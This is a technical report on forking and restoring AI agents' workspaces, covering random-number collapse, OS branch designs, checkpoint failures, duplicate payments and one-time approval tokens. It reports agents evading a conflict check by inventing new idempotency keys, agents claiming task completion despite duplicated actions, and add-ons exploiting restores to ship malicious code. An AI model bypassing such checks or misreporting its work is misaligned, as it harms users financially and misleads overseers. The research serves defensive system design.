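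Models also favour particular numbers when asked to choose at random. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 always gave the same integer when asked for a random one from −10 to 10. It also kept repeating one four-digit PIN out of 10,000 possible ones. Most of the other models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) attributes such biases to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests.

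### How alike are longer answers?

A user who forks an agent to try several solutions also wants the copies to have different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and used software to score their similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.82.

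Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. In their tests, between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect explains only part of their similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that gave exactly one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, so two answers drawn at random from that group have a 72% chance of both using the river. The researchers found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Someone who wants ten different solutions should therefore probably give the ten copies different instructions as well as different seeds.

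### Getting secrets from the operating system

Reseeding the sampler gives each copy new draws but doesn't change the probabilities, so a password that had a 0.36 probability of being chosen still does. Giving the copies different instructions may make their choices more varied, but it doesn't make a password hard to guess. An agent therefore needs another source for passwords, keys and unique identifiers, and several of the obvious sources fail after a fork.

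| Source of the random value | What can go wrong after a fork |
|---|---|
| The model writes a random-looking string and uses it as a seed | Both copies may favour the same string |
| The model works through a random number algorithm in its reasoning | The algorithm's state is in the context, so both copies continue from it |
| The model writes and runs a program with a fixed seed | Both programs produce the same numbers |
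| A tool keeps its own generator between calls | The fork may copy the generator's state |
| A tool asks the operating system each time | The copies may match if a snapshot included the operating system |

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the first source by having each model write 1,000 random strings of 16 characters. Every model used some characters far more often than others.

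*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that powerful models could produce fairly good random numbers by following an algorithm or using tools, and warned that programmers often put a fixed seed in their code. It proposed a sampler that remembers its state between calls. That could work well for a single agent, but after a fork the sampler would have to reseed or run outside the copied state for the copies to draw different numbers.

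The operating system is the best source of randomness for secrets. The command `openssl rand`, for example, starts a new process that gets fresh data from the kernel, so neither the model's biases nor an old library state affects the result. Coding agents can run it but don't always do so. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used such a command when asked to "generate" a password, but could write one itself when asked to "suggest" one. Wording also mattered when the request didn't mention a password. Some agents often used a properly random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could write one themselves when the request left out "secure". Irregular therefore recommends technical controls that block or replace passwords written by the model, with written instructions to the agent only as a second line of defence.

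The operating system's random number generator must also be safe to copy. Copies of an agent that share one kernel get different random bytes from it. But if two sandboxes start from the same E2B snapshot, and that snapshot includes the state of the kernel's generator, both agents could run `openssl rand` right after the restore and get the same password. The service that restores them should therefore delay each agent's first command until the kernel has reseeded its generator.

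## Operating-system proposals for forking an agent's workspace

A fork that copies only the conversation leaves both agents working on the same files, and one that also copies the files still leaves out the running programs. Since 2025, several research groups have designed ways to copy the whole workspace. These designs keep some of fork()'s rules and reverse others, mainly because copies of an agent often compete to produce the one result that is kept.

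### The cost of saving and restoring a workspace

Xu and colleagues describe three ways to return an agent to an earlier state. A program can replay every command from the start, which takes longer the more commands the agent has run. It can reverse each action in turn, but many actions, such as deleting a file, can't be reversed. Or it can save a snapshot and restore it. In October 2025 they published timings for six snapshot mechanisms.

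| Mechanism | Seconds to save and restore, with no added data | With 2 GB of changed memory | With 2 GB of changed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | 0.060 | 1.445 | Not supported |
| Docker | 0.416 | Not supported | 6.915 |
| Podman | 0.835 | Not supported | 12.914 |
| checkpoint-lite, the group's prototype | 0.418 | 1.757 | 4.622 |
| Podman with CRIU | 1.657 | 18.154 | 26.648 |
| AWS virtual machine | 353 | No figure | No figure |

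Docker and Podman run programs in containers. Their snapshots save a container's files but not the contents of its memory. Restoring a saved state on AWS takes 353 seconds, so doing it 100 times would take almost ten hours.

Xu and colleagues also found that turning exploration off reduced an agent's accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 30.6% to 3.4%. This mainly shows that agents need to try things and see the results. The 20-point gain from starting searches at intermediate states is better evidence for forking, though it was measured on a selected set of tasks.

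They concluded that agents need a fork that takes microseconds, keeps each copy's file changes in a separate layer that someone can later merge or discard, and prevents a child's write to a socket from corrupting the parent's stream.

Databases would need their own fork operation, since the database system can best determine which of its data can be shared. Xu and colleagues noted that the database service Neon took seconds to create a branch. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) later tested Neon and four other database systems by repeatedly creating a branch, changing it and evaluating the result, as an exploring agent would. None of the five completed the benchmark, even at a modest scale.

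### Branch contexts, step by step

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, proposed an operating-system feature called a branch context, which combines a private view of the files with a group of processes. Suppose an agent wants to try three fixes for a bug:

1. The agent's process requests three branches. The original workspace becomes read-only for as long as they exist.
2. Each branch gets an empty layer for its changes. When branch 2 first edits `parser.py`, the system copies that file into branch 2's layer, while the other branches still read the original. If a branch deletes a file, its layer stores a marker that hides the original.
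3. Branch 1 fails its tests and aborts, so the system discards its layer.
4. Branch 2 passes its tests and commits. The system applies its deletions and changed files to the original workspace.
5. Branch 3 started from a workspace that is now out of date, so the system terminates it. If it tries to commit first, it gets the error ESTALE.
6. Branch 2's process can then replace the parent and take over its process ID.

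Freezing the parent departs from fork(), which lets both processes continue. If the parent could edit `parser.py` while branch 2 was doing the same, someone would have to merge the two versions. Freezing avoids this merge, but nobody can change the original workspace until the branches finish. A branch can also create its own branches, which commit only to the branch that created them.

When the first commit wins, a quick but poor fix may beat a better one that takes longer to test. Wang and Zheng's Python library therefore also offers a method that runs all the candidates, scores them and commits the best. Neither method can combine useful changes from two branches.

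A POSIX child keeps its new process ID until it exits, but the winner in a branch context can take over the parent's ID, so a program that was waiting for the parent can treat the two as one continuous process. This resembles exec, which also replaces what a process is running without changing its ID.

The new call, branch(), also reverses fork()'s return values. The parent receives 0, and the three children receive 1, 2 and 3. Each child can use its number to choose which fix to try, whereas children created by separate fork() calls all receive 0.

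Wang and Zheng share the motivation of Baumann and colleagues, who criticised fork() for letting a child inherit everything by default. Callers of branch() use flags to choose what to separate. One flag, BR_CLOSE_FDS, closes the inherited file descriptors so that each child has to reopen its files inside its own branch. But the flag is optional, so a programmer who forgets it gets fork()'s old behaviour, including shared connections. It is also less precise than FD_CLOFORK, which a program can set on individual descriptors.

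### BranchFS and the branch() prototype

Wang and Zheng built the file part first, as a program called BranchFS that needs no administrator rights. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds in a directory of 100 files and 310 in one of 10,000, because BranchFS only creates an empty layer. The time to finish a branch depends on how much it has changed:

| Changed data | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
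| 1 KB | 0.32 milliseconds | 0.32 milliseconds |
| 100 KB | 0.51 milliseconds | 0.37 milliseconds |
| 1 MB | 2.1 milliseconds | 0.89 milliseconds |

An agent typically waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for its model, so these delays hardly matter. Files are read at 1,655 megabytes per second with BranchFS, compared with 8,800 without it. A faster mode reaches 7,236 but requires an administrator privilege that BranchFS otherwise doesn't need. If a file in the branch is a link to an absolute path outside it, the agent reaches the real file, which BranchFS doesn't protect.

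BranchFS can't reliably control processes. To stop everything a branch has started, a program can put the branch's first process into a control group, a set of processes that Linux can terminate together. But if that process starts a child just before the program moves it into the group, the child stays outside the group and survives when the group is terminated. A single branch() call would create the process, its file layer and its group together, so the process couldn't start a child before joining the group. FD_CLOFORK addresses a similar race between threads.

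When Wang and Zheng published the paper in February 2026, branch() was only a design, and their workshop slides still listed a prototype as future work. They have since presented a prototype at Open Source Summit 2026, consisting of three patches for Linux 6.17 that can create, commit and abort branches and terminate the losing ones. On an emulated machine, creating branches took 61 to 70 microseconds and committing took 12 to 25. They called these figures a sanity check rather than a final benchmark.

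The prototype accepts the flag BR_ISOLATE, which is meant to stop branches from sending signals to one another, but doesn't enforce it yet. A program could therefore request isolation, receive no error and still have one branch kill another's test run. Copying memory as part of a branch and nesting branches are also unfinished. The patches are not part of Linux. At the time of the talk, Wang and Zheng had not yet submitted them to the Linux developers, who had earlier refused the much smaller O_CLOFORK flag.

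### BunshinRL and the copied process tree

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that go well. Some methods compare several attempts at the same task, and each attempt needs its own workspace. If a workspace with a browser and other desktop programs takes four gigabytes of memory, 256 attempts take a terabyte. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, November 2026) describes a mechanism called BunshinFork that reduces this memory use by forking workspaces.

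Calling fork() on every process in a workspace would produce the wrong process tree. If browser A had started two helpers, B and C, the copies A′, B′ and C′ would be children of A, B and C, although B′ and C′ should be children of A′. BunshinFork instead briefly freezes the workspace, records its processes, threads, open descriptors and pending signals, and snapshots the files at the same moment. It then rebuilds the whole tree in a new container. Memory is copy-on-write, so the freeze doesn't last longer when the programs hold more data. The original resumes without waiting for disk writes.

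BunshinFork copies every thread, like the rejected forkall(), but avoids some of the repeated work by copying the files too. If a thread has written four of ten records when the fork happens, the original and the copy each write the remaining six to their own version of the file. Each file ends up with ten records, whereas with forkall() both threads would write to the same file and leave it with 16.

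BunshinFork also preserves process IDs, which fork() does not. Each container has its own set of IDs, so the browser can be process 40 in the original and in every copy, even though the host machine assigns each one a different number. Programs store IDs, and a stored ID would be wrong if the copied process had a new one. If the browser has recorded that its helper is process 41, the copied browser can still use that number to stop the copied helper.

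When both ends of a socket connection are in the workspace, such as a browser and a web server, BunshinFork copies both and restores the connection. It closes connections to outside services, and each copy has to open its own. Closing them is the simplest way to meet Xu and colleagues' demand, since a copy without the parent's connection can't corrupt it. But reconnecting doesn't replace a copied login token, so several copies may return to a website as the same user.

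The table compares these choices with the POSIX rules. An empty cell means that the design leaves the point open.

| | fork() | branch() | BunshinFork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Keeps running | Can't change the workspace until the branches finish | Pauses briefly, then keeps running |
| Result of the call | 0 in the child, the child's ID in the parent | 1, 2, 3 and so on in the children, 0 in the parent | None, because the copied programs made no call |
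| Process ID | New in the child | New, but the winner can take the parent's | Same inside the container, new outside |
| Threads | Only the one that called fork() | | All |
| Files | Shared | A separate layer for each branch | A separate layer for each copy |
| Outside connections | Shared | Shared, unless a flag closes them | Closed, and reopened by each copy |
| End of the copies | Each exits on its own | The first to commit ends the others | |

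### Memory, speed and training results

Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on tasks from the benchmarks OSWorld, which covers desktop programs, and WebArena, which covers websites. They compared BunshinRL with CRIU and with AgentENV, which forks small virtual machines.

On OSWorld, BunshinRL's peak memory was 30% lower than CRIU's and 26% lower than AgentENV's. An epoch (one pass through the training tasks) took 1.3 times as long with CRIU and 1.2 times as long with AgentENV as with BunshinRL. On WebArena, BunshinRL needed 43% less memory than AgentENV. A full batch of CRIU workspaces didn't fit in the server's 256 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers ran fewer at once, and the epoch took 2.4 times as long as with BunshinRL.

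BunshinRL also uses forks to save time. If an attempt begins with the same tool calls as an earlier one, it can start from a saved copy of the workspace those calls produced. The system can also predict the next tool call and run it in a fork while the model is still working out its next action. If the prediction is right, the agent continues in that fork; otherwise, the system discards the fork.

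Together, these two methods shortened an OSWorld epoch by 18%, from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes. The paper's summary gives 23%, which matches the increase in speed rather than the time saved. By the third epoch, 65% of tool calls used a saved or predicted result. The average reward in each of five epochs was the same with and without these methods, which is reassuring, but the test covered only one fairly small model and a short training run.

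The paper doesn't report how long a single fork takes. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the mechanism and gives timings for it. With 16 copies running at once, cloning took about ten seconds, compared with more than 50 for CRIU. This is much faster, but still far from the microseconds that Xu and colleagues wanted. Much of the remaining time goes into collecting details about each process, and a workspace with the Chromium browser had 168 processes.

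*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) avoids changing the Linux kernel. It runs the workspace on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the kernel, so the records of the workspace's processes, files and sockets are data that gVisor can copy. In a test with Innovus, a chip-design program, a fork took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save a session, restart the program and load the session. Six forked copies that had each done some separate work used 12.2 gigabytes in total, compared with 27.9 for six restored sessions. DeltaBox is faster still, at a few milliseconds, but Guo and colleagues point out that it needs a modified kernel.

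### What the copy may do

TClone gives each branch a security profile when it forks, whereas fork() normally lets a copy keep all its parent's rights. To make the profiles, the researchers record which files and system functions a person needs when using an application, and an agent's branch may use only those. So a branch that edits a document can't read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. The recordings miss some things that agents need, because agents run scripts where a person would click. Tasks such as installing software need such varied access that TClone leaves them to a separate policy.

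Zhang's Agent libOS checks whether a copy's saved permissions are still valid and removes those that allow only a limited number of uses. If it kept them, both copies might be able to make a payment that the user had approved only once. The fork also discards any model action pending at the checkpoint, much as a child process under POSIX does not inherit asynchronous input and output operations.

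### Random numbers in copied workspaces

BunshinRL describes no step that reseeds random number generators after a fork. Its containers share the host's kernel, so random bytes from the kernel still differ between copies, but a generator inside a program continues from its copied state. As with a resumed virtual machine, neither process ID checks nor fork handlers would detect the copy. It is unclear whether BunshinFork clears memory marked MADV_WIPEONFORK.

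TimeTravelContainer raises the same question. Guo and colleagues stress that a program running in it isn't notified when it is forked. This is convenient for chip-design software that nobody can modify, but it also means nothing prompts the copy to replace its keys or identifiers. A developer who uses either system for more than experiments would have to arrange for their replacement separately.

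Researchers sometimes want copies to have the same random numbers so that they can compare them fairly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored agents from saved states in a benchmark where tools fail at random. In each test, all 120 copies exactly matched their saved state in everything the snapshot recorded, but the snapshot didn't include the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. The copies continued from different points in that stream, so a tool call could fail in one copy but not in another. The researchers fixed this by saving the position and restoring it before each run. The same fix would be wrong for a password generator, because its copies need different random numbers.

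Reusing one random result can also distort training. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) analyses what happens when all attempts in a group receive the same saved tool result. Suppose the model can choose between a safe action that always earns 1 point and a risky tool call that has a 30% chance of earning 10 points and otherwise earns nothing. The risky call is better because it earns 3 points on average.

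If the attempts in a group share one result, the risky call beats the safe action in 30% of groups and loses in 70%. The training rescales rewards within each group, so a win by nine points counts no more than a loss by one. The average update is then proportional to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which trains the model to avoid the better action. Gupta proved this for a simple model with two actions but did not measure it when training a language model. BunshinRL cites the result as a caution. Rewards did not change in its runs, which suggests that the problem was small there, but tasks whose tools return more random results could be affected more.

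### StateFork and Waypoint

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released StateFork and Waypoint for developers in June 2026. StateFork gives agent software one set of commands for running programs, saving the workspace and restoring it, whether the workspace is in a Docker container, a small virtual machine or Waypoint. According to DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), Waypoint was previously called checkpoint-lite, the prototype in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. It saves processes with CRIU and stores changed files in separate layers.

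DAPLab's developers underestimated the importance of the terminal. An agent might move to a project directory, set MODE to "debug" and start a server in the background. If the restored agent gets a new terminal, its next command may run in the wrong directory and without the MODE setting, even though every file is correct. The system has to restore the terminal device as well as the shell, because the shell depends on it.

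The developers tested this on Terminal-Bench, using the same search method with several ways of saving the workspace. As a baseline, 20 separate attempts from a clean start solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. Docker, which saves only files, did about as well. Podman with CRIU also saves memory but did worse. DAPLab blames its slow checkpoints and the missing terminal state, but the test doesn't separate the two causes. Waypoint matched the baseline result in under ten minutes and later exceeded it.

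This is some evidence against Wang and Zheng's view that copying files covers most current uses because today's coding agents mainly save files. Copying files may be enough for an agent that starts each command in a fresh shell, but an agent that has spent an hour setting up servers and a terminal session would lose much of that work.

### Actions outside the workspace

None of these forks can undo a branch's effects outside the workspace. Wang and Zheng state that aborting a branch doesn't undo network traffic or messages to other processes, and the TClone paper gives emails and online payments as examples of such effects. Both suggest holding outside actions until a branch is chosen, and TClone can also cut a branch's network access or ask the user for approval.

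Holding an action works well for a final email but badly for a request whose answer the agent needs. For example, an agent that must book a flight before choosing a hotel near the right airport has no confirmed flight while the booking is held. It could plan with an assumed answer, but the real one may be different when the system sends the request.

Xu and colleagues would rather change the services, and suggest interfaces that keep a separate version of the data for each branch, much as Amazon's storage service S3 can keep old versions of a file. DAPLab says that local checkpoints are not enough for remote services and is working on this problem with the company Veris.ai.

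*Planarian* (2026) goes further by including the affected state of remote services in its snapshots, along with local files and processes, even if a service offers no way to save a checkpoint. A rollback restores the local and remote state but leaves the agent's context unchanged, which still includes the failed attempt. Rollback could suit a calendar entry or a database record, which a program can change back, but it can't undo the effect of a message that someone has already read.

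## Restored agents that repeat payments and reuse approvals

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo the payments it made after that checkpoint, but the agent no longer has a record of them and may pay again. Ordinary programs run a similar risk when a connection breaks during a request, so they send an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request. This works only if the program sends the same key again, and a restored agent often generates a new one.

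### How an idempotency key prevents a second payment

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a price to $500 is idempotent, but transferring $500 is not. Suppose a program requests a transfer and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The program can't tell whether the bank made the transfer. If it repeats the request, the bank may pay twice, and if it gives up, the bank may never pay.

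To make a retry safe, the program generates a key before the first request and sends it with every attempt. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company handles these keys. In the first version of its interface, the server saves its first response under the key. When the same key arrives again, the server returns the saved response and makes no second payment. If the details of the request have changed, such as the amount, it returns an error. Jena and Dalal (2025) proposed a common format for such keys on the web in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*. Their draft standard, which expired in April 2026, lists Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and many others that already use some form of the method.

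The protection lasts only while Stripe keeps the key, which it does for at least 24 hours. Once Stripe deletes the key, a retry can start a new payment. The program must also still have the key, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers whose program may restart between attempts to save the key and send it with every attempt.

Copies need different nonces, but copies attempting the same payment need the same idempotency key. If a program restored from a snapshot still has its old random number generator state, it may generate the same key as before, and the bank will recognise it. Reseeding the generator protects the program's nonces but removes this accidental protection against paying twice. A program that saves its key before the snapshot can reuse it after the restore and avoid paying twice, whether or not the generator is reseeded.

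### A $500 transfer made twice

In ACRFence's main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent writes a unique reference for the transfer as the idempotency key, and the bank pays. The agent then crashes while confirming the receipt, and the framework (the software that runs the agent's loop) restores it from a checkpoint taken before the transfer.

| Step | Program that saved its key | Restored agent |
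|---|---|---|
| First request | Sends key K1, and the bank pays $500 | Sends key K1, and the bank pays $500 |
| Failure | Loses the reply but still has K1 | Returns to a state in which K1 doesn't exist yet |
| Second request | Sends K1, and the bank returns its saved reply | Writes and sends K2, and the bank pays another $500 |
| Bob receives | $500 | $1,000 |

The agent writes a different key because sampling and rounding can change a model's text between runs. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records, since each has its own reference.

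Zheng and colleagues tested this using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and simulated outside services, including a bank. The checkpoint came just before an action that couldn't be undone. All ten restored runs repeated the action, compared with none of ten runs without a restore. This is good evidence that restoring caused the duplicates, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. A true rate of 75% would still produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The test also covered only one model.

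Agents that still have their key usually reuse it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services. Most runs included a fault such as a timeout, but none restored an agent. In one part of the study, every service accepted keys. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. There were only two cases of an agent replacing a key it had already sent, and in both the action happened twice. This suggests that the restored agents in ACRFence paid again mainly because the restore had removed the key from their context.

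Other tests give less reason to trust the model to manage the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a 20-billion-parameter model continue 17 tasks in which code had failed partway through. The model often gave a repeated operation a new key. In one variant, the software detected three repeats and reported a conflict, and each time the model got around the refusal by writing a new key. The test was small and used a single prompt, but they also cite *When to cross the Rubicon* (2026), a study of agents that crash, which found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. It is safer for ordinary software to create the key, store it and attach it to every attempt.

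### Approvals that work again after a restore

Some approvals are meant to work only once. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a token that permits one deletion. The agent uses the token. If someone then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, it has the token again but no record of having used it.

A server that checks only the token's cryptographic signature will accept a used token, because the signature is still valid, but a server that also keeps a list of used tokens will refuse it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the first kind of server accepted a used token in both attempts, and the second kind refused every time.

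The test made only two attempts, but more would probably have had the same result because a signature check gives the same answer every time. The greater limitation is that the approval service was simulated, so the test doesn't show how many real services fail to keep such a list. The approval in this example also wasn't tied to a particular customer, so the restored agent could use it to delete another customer's data. The approval log would then show approval for only one of the two customers whose data was deleted.

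Restoring a system can also roll back its list of used tokens. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and issues access tokens. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, a one-time token permits a single request, after which Vault revokes it automatically. A 2024 bug report cited in ACRFence describes a one-time token used to create a snapshot of Vault's database. When the database was later restored, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it. Presumably Vault saved the snapshot before it had revoked the token. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows that a record of use protects against restores only if it is kept outside the restored state.

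Checking against the list also requires care. HashiCorp's security notice *HCSEC-2025-17* (2025) describes a fault in Vault's record of used one-time codes. Vault did not recognise a used code if its form had changed slightly. HashiCorp has since fixed the fault.

### Reports from 12 frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also found at least 45 reports of repeated or leftover actions in 12 agent frameworks. LangChain's LangGraph had the most, with eight or more reports of tools running again when an agent resumed. Users of CrewAI reported agents that ran twice and sent emails again, and users of n8n reported repeated charges after retries. None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

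The survey shows that the problem is widespread, but some of the reports don't concern restored checkpoints. In LiveKit, for example, tools ran twice because the agent had begun a reply early. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a framework, so it doesn't show which frameworks are safer.

Some developers acknowledge the problem. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that steps can run again and said the framework's architecture made this hard to fix. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it.

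### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues studied what happens after a restore that works as designed. They distinguish five kinds of failure:

- **Missing internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For instance, an agent remembers that it checked a configuration file, but the restore replaces the file with an older version that it never checked.
- **Parts from different moments.** The checkpoint includes everything, but its parts don't belong together, as in the earlier example of Cline, where the conversation reports a test of files that are no longer there.
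- **A changed outside world.** The agent has a list of employees who may receive a confidential document, but one of them has left the company since the checkpoint.
- **A different result the second time.** A release test checks a random selection of features. The first run finds a fault, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the restore, the test selects other features and passes.
- **A forgotten outside effect.** An agent creates a new access key at a cloud service and crashes before noting its name. The restored agent creates another one, and the first stays active without anyone keeping track of it.

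The researchers measured how often these failures occur using 347 task traces from Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, another set of agent tasks. They ran each task in five systems with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and checked what had changed. They repeated the work after the checkpoint three times to see whether the results differed.

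The table shows the share of runs with each failure. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation and progress, Hermes and Cline mainly save its project files, and E2B saves the whole sandbox.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Parts from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
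| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Different result the second time | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Forgotten outside effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves all the sandbox's files and memory at the same moment, so nothing inside the sandbox is missing or older than the rest. If the agent's conversation is stored on another machine, as in some of the designs described earlier, a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include it and both failures can occur. A full snapshot also doesn't prevent the other three failures, which come from the outside world or from repeating the work.

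Hermes and Cline had the second failure most often because they can restore files without restoring the conversation to the same point. The systems also save checkpoints at different times, so Wu and colleagues warn against treating the table as a security ranking.

The researchers counted a difference if it could make the task fail or change its outcome. This includes many ordinary mistakes, so the highest figures don't mean that two thirds of restores were dangerous. But the researchers also chose 30 confirmed failures and showed that a malicious add-on could exploit every one. In three separate demonstrations, an agent released malicious code as verified, forwarded mail from a real mailbox instead of a test one, and paid an invoice twice on one approval.

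The 2.3% figure probably understates the risk for agents that handle money or messages. Most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, so the agents had few outside actions to repeat.

### What "now" means after a restore

An agent's notes can become wrong even when the restore reproduces every word. Suppose an agent writes at 10:00, "The office is open now, so I can call." If someone restores the agent at 22:00, the note is no longer true. A note that said "The office is open from 9:00 to 17:00" would still be correct, and the agent could compare it with the clock.

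Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in the agents' saved states. The most common were "now" (222 times), "current state" (178), "this environment" (87) and "currently" (83). Words about the past can change meaning too. After a restore, "previous run" could mean the run before the checkpoint or the one that the restore discarded.

The researchers recommend saving exact times, versions and names instead. This makes an outdated note easier to recognise but doesn't update it. An agent that has saved "Anna is the manager as of 3 March" still has to check whether she is the manager today.

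### Acting first or recording first

The framework cannot prevent forgotten payments by timing its checkpoints carefully, because the payment and the checkpoint happen on different machines and a crash can always come between them.

| Order | What exists after a crash between the steps | What the restored agent may do | Failures in 96 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | A payment without a record | Pay again | 90 |
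| Record, then act | A record without a payment | Skip the payment | 93 |

Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 small workflows, made up of 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as cloud servers. They found that neither order is safe when a crash happens between the two steps. They caused a failure at that point in every test, so the results don't measure how often agents fail in normal use.

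It is safer for the framework to use three steps: store the intended payment with a key, send the request, and record the result. If it crashes before recording the result, it sends the same request with the stored key. The bank pays if it hasn't already done so and otherwise returns its earlier reply. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets out similar rules for each point where an agent might crash. If the crash comes before the request, the system retries with the stored key. If a service has already created something but the receipt is missing, the system queries the service with the same key and quarantines the result until it passes the usual checks.

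The stored key must survive the restore. If the framework keeps it in a file inside the sandbox, restoring an older snapshot erases the file along with every other change made there after the checkpoint.

### When both copies run at once

Zheng et al. and Wu et al. tested only restored agents and never ran the original and a copy at the same time, so their failure rates don't apply directly to live forks.

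Some of the mechanisms clearly apply to running copies too. If two copies both decide to pay Bob and each writes its own reference, the bank can't tell that the payments are connected. A server that keeps no record of used approvals will accept the same token from both copies. Neither failure requires a restore, though none of these studies measured how often live copies would make the same payment.

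Idempotency keys also work for live copies, provided both send the same one. In Jena and Dalal's draft, the server should return a conflict error if the second request arrives while it is still processing the first. Stripe advises waiting in that case, then trying again with the same key. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models handle retries, specifies a service that combines simultaneous requests with the same key and details but treats requests with different keys as separate. With a list of used approvals, the server must check a token and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise both copies could pass the check before the server marks the token.

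Failures caused by old state depend more on the delay between saving and restoring, which a live fork doesn't have. If the fork copies the whole sandbox at once, all its parts also come from the same moment. These failures could still develop as the copies keep running, for instance if one changes a website that the other has already read, but the measured rates come only from restores.

### Comparing the remedies

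Three kinds of remedy keep information about outside actions in different places.

| Remedy | What happens when an agent repeats an action | Main weakness | Two live copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of use at the service | The service refuses it or returns the earlier result | Every service must keep such a record | Protected, if the service checks and records in one step |
| Log of effects on the agent's side | The framework returns the logged result | A crash can come before the result reaches the log | Protected only if both use the same log |
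| Declared fork when the action differs | A checker blocks a changed action until someone declares a new branch | The checker may misjudge the agent's intention | Not covered by the published design |

A record at the service is the strongest protection because every copy of the agent uses the same service. Li found that duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted idempotency keys. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without any other change to the system. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key later.

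Tying the record to the payment's purpose would also guard against repeat payments made under new keys. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking agents' proposed actions, ties each payment to an obligation, such as the deposit for a particular hotel booking. If an agent proposes to pay the same deposit again under a new key, the system rejects the payment or sends it for review. Such a system would have matched Bob's second $500 payment to the same obligation as the first. But someone has to define the obligation, and the restored agent must not be able to invent a new one.

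The software can also calculate the key from the content of the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that calculates the key from selected fields and returns the earlier result to any matching request for 24 hours by default. If the fields are the recipient and the amount, a restored agent that sends Bob $500 again produces the same key. An agent that pays Bob $500 for each of two invoices also produces the same key both times, unless the invoice number is one of the fields.

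Trofimov and Novikov examined this trade-off in recorded runs of agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. In 30 cases, an agent had done harm while recovering from code that failed halfway. A key based on content would have matched all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of these cases, depending on which details counted. It would also have matched actions the task required in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again. In ten of the harmful cases, the agent had deleted something or made a wrong new change instead of repeating an action, and a record of past actions does little to prevent such first-time mistakes.

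An agent can also ask the service whether a payment has gone through before repeating it. In Li's tests, the six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the service had carried out the request and only the reply was lost. But when the original request was still on its way, they found nothing, tried again and caused duplicates in 56% of runs. A restored agent may not even remember that there was an earlier request to ask about. The agent's final report may not reveal the mistake either, since in 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

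Logs of effects usually don't need the service's cooperation. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* describes software that records the result of every model call and tool call in a database. A crashed agent can then resume after its last recorded step, much as it can with Anthropic's session log. The database also preserves the model's earlier choices, such as a payment reference it has already written. If the agent crashes after the payment but before the database records it, the software still needs a stored key to retry safely.

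DBOS also lets a developer fork a recorded run. The fork receives the results of the steps before a chosen step and runs the rest itself. This is useful for finding out why an agent made a mistake. But if the original paid a bill in step 6 and the fork starts there, the fork may pay it again. A developer who forks a run for testing should connect it to test services or block its outside actions.

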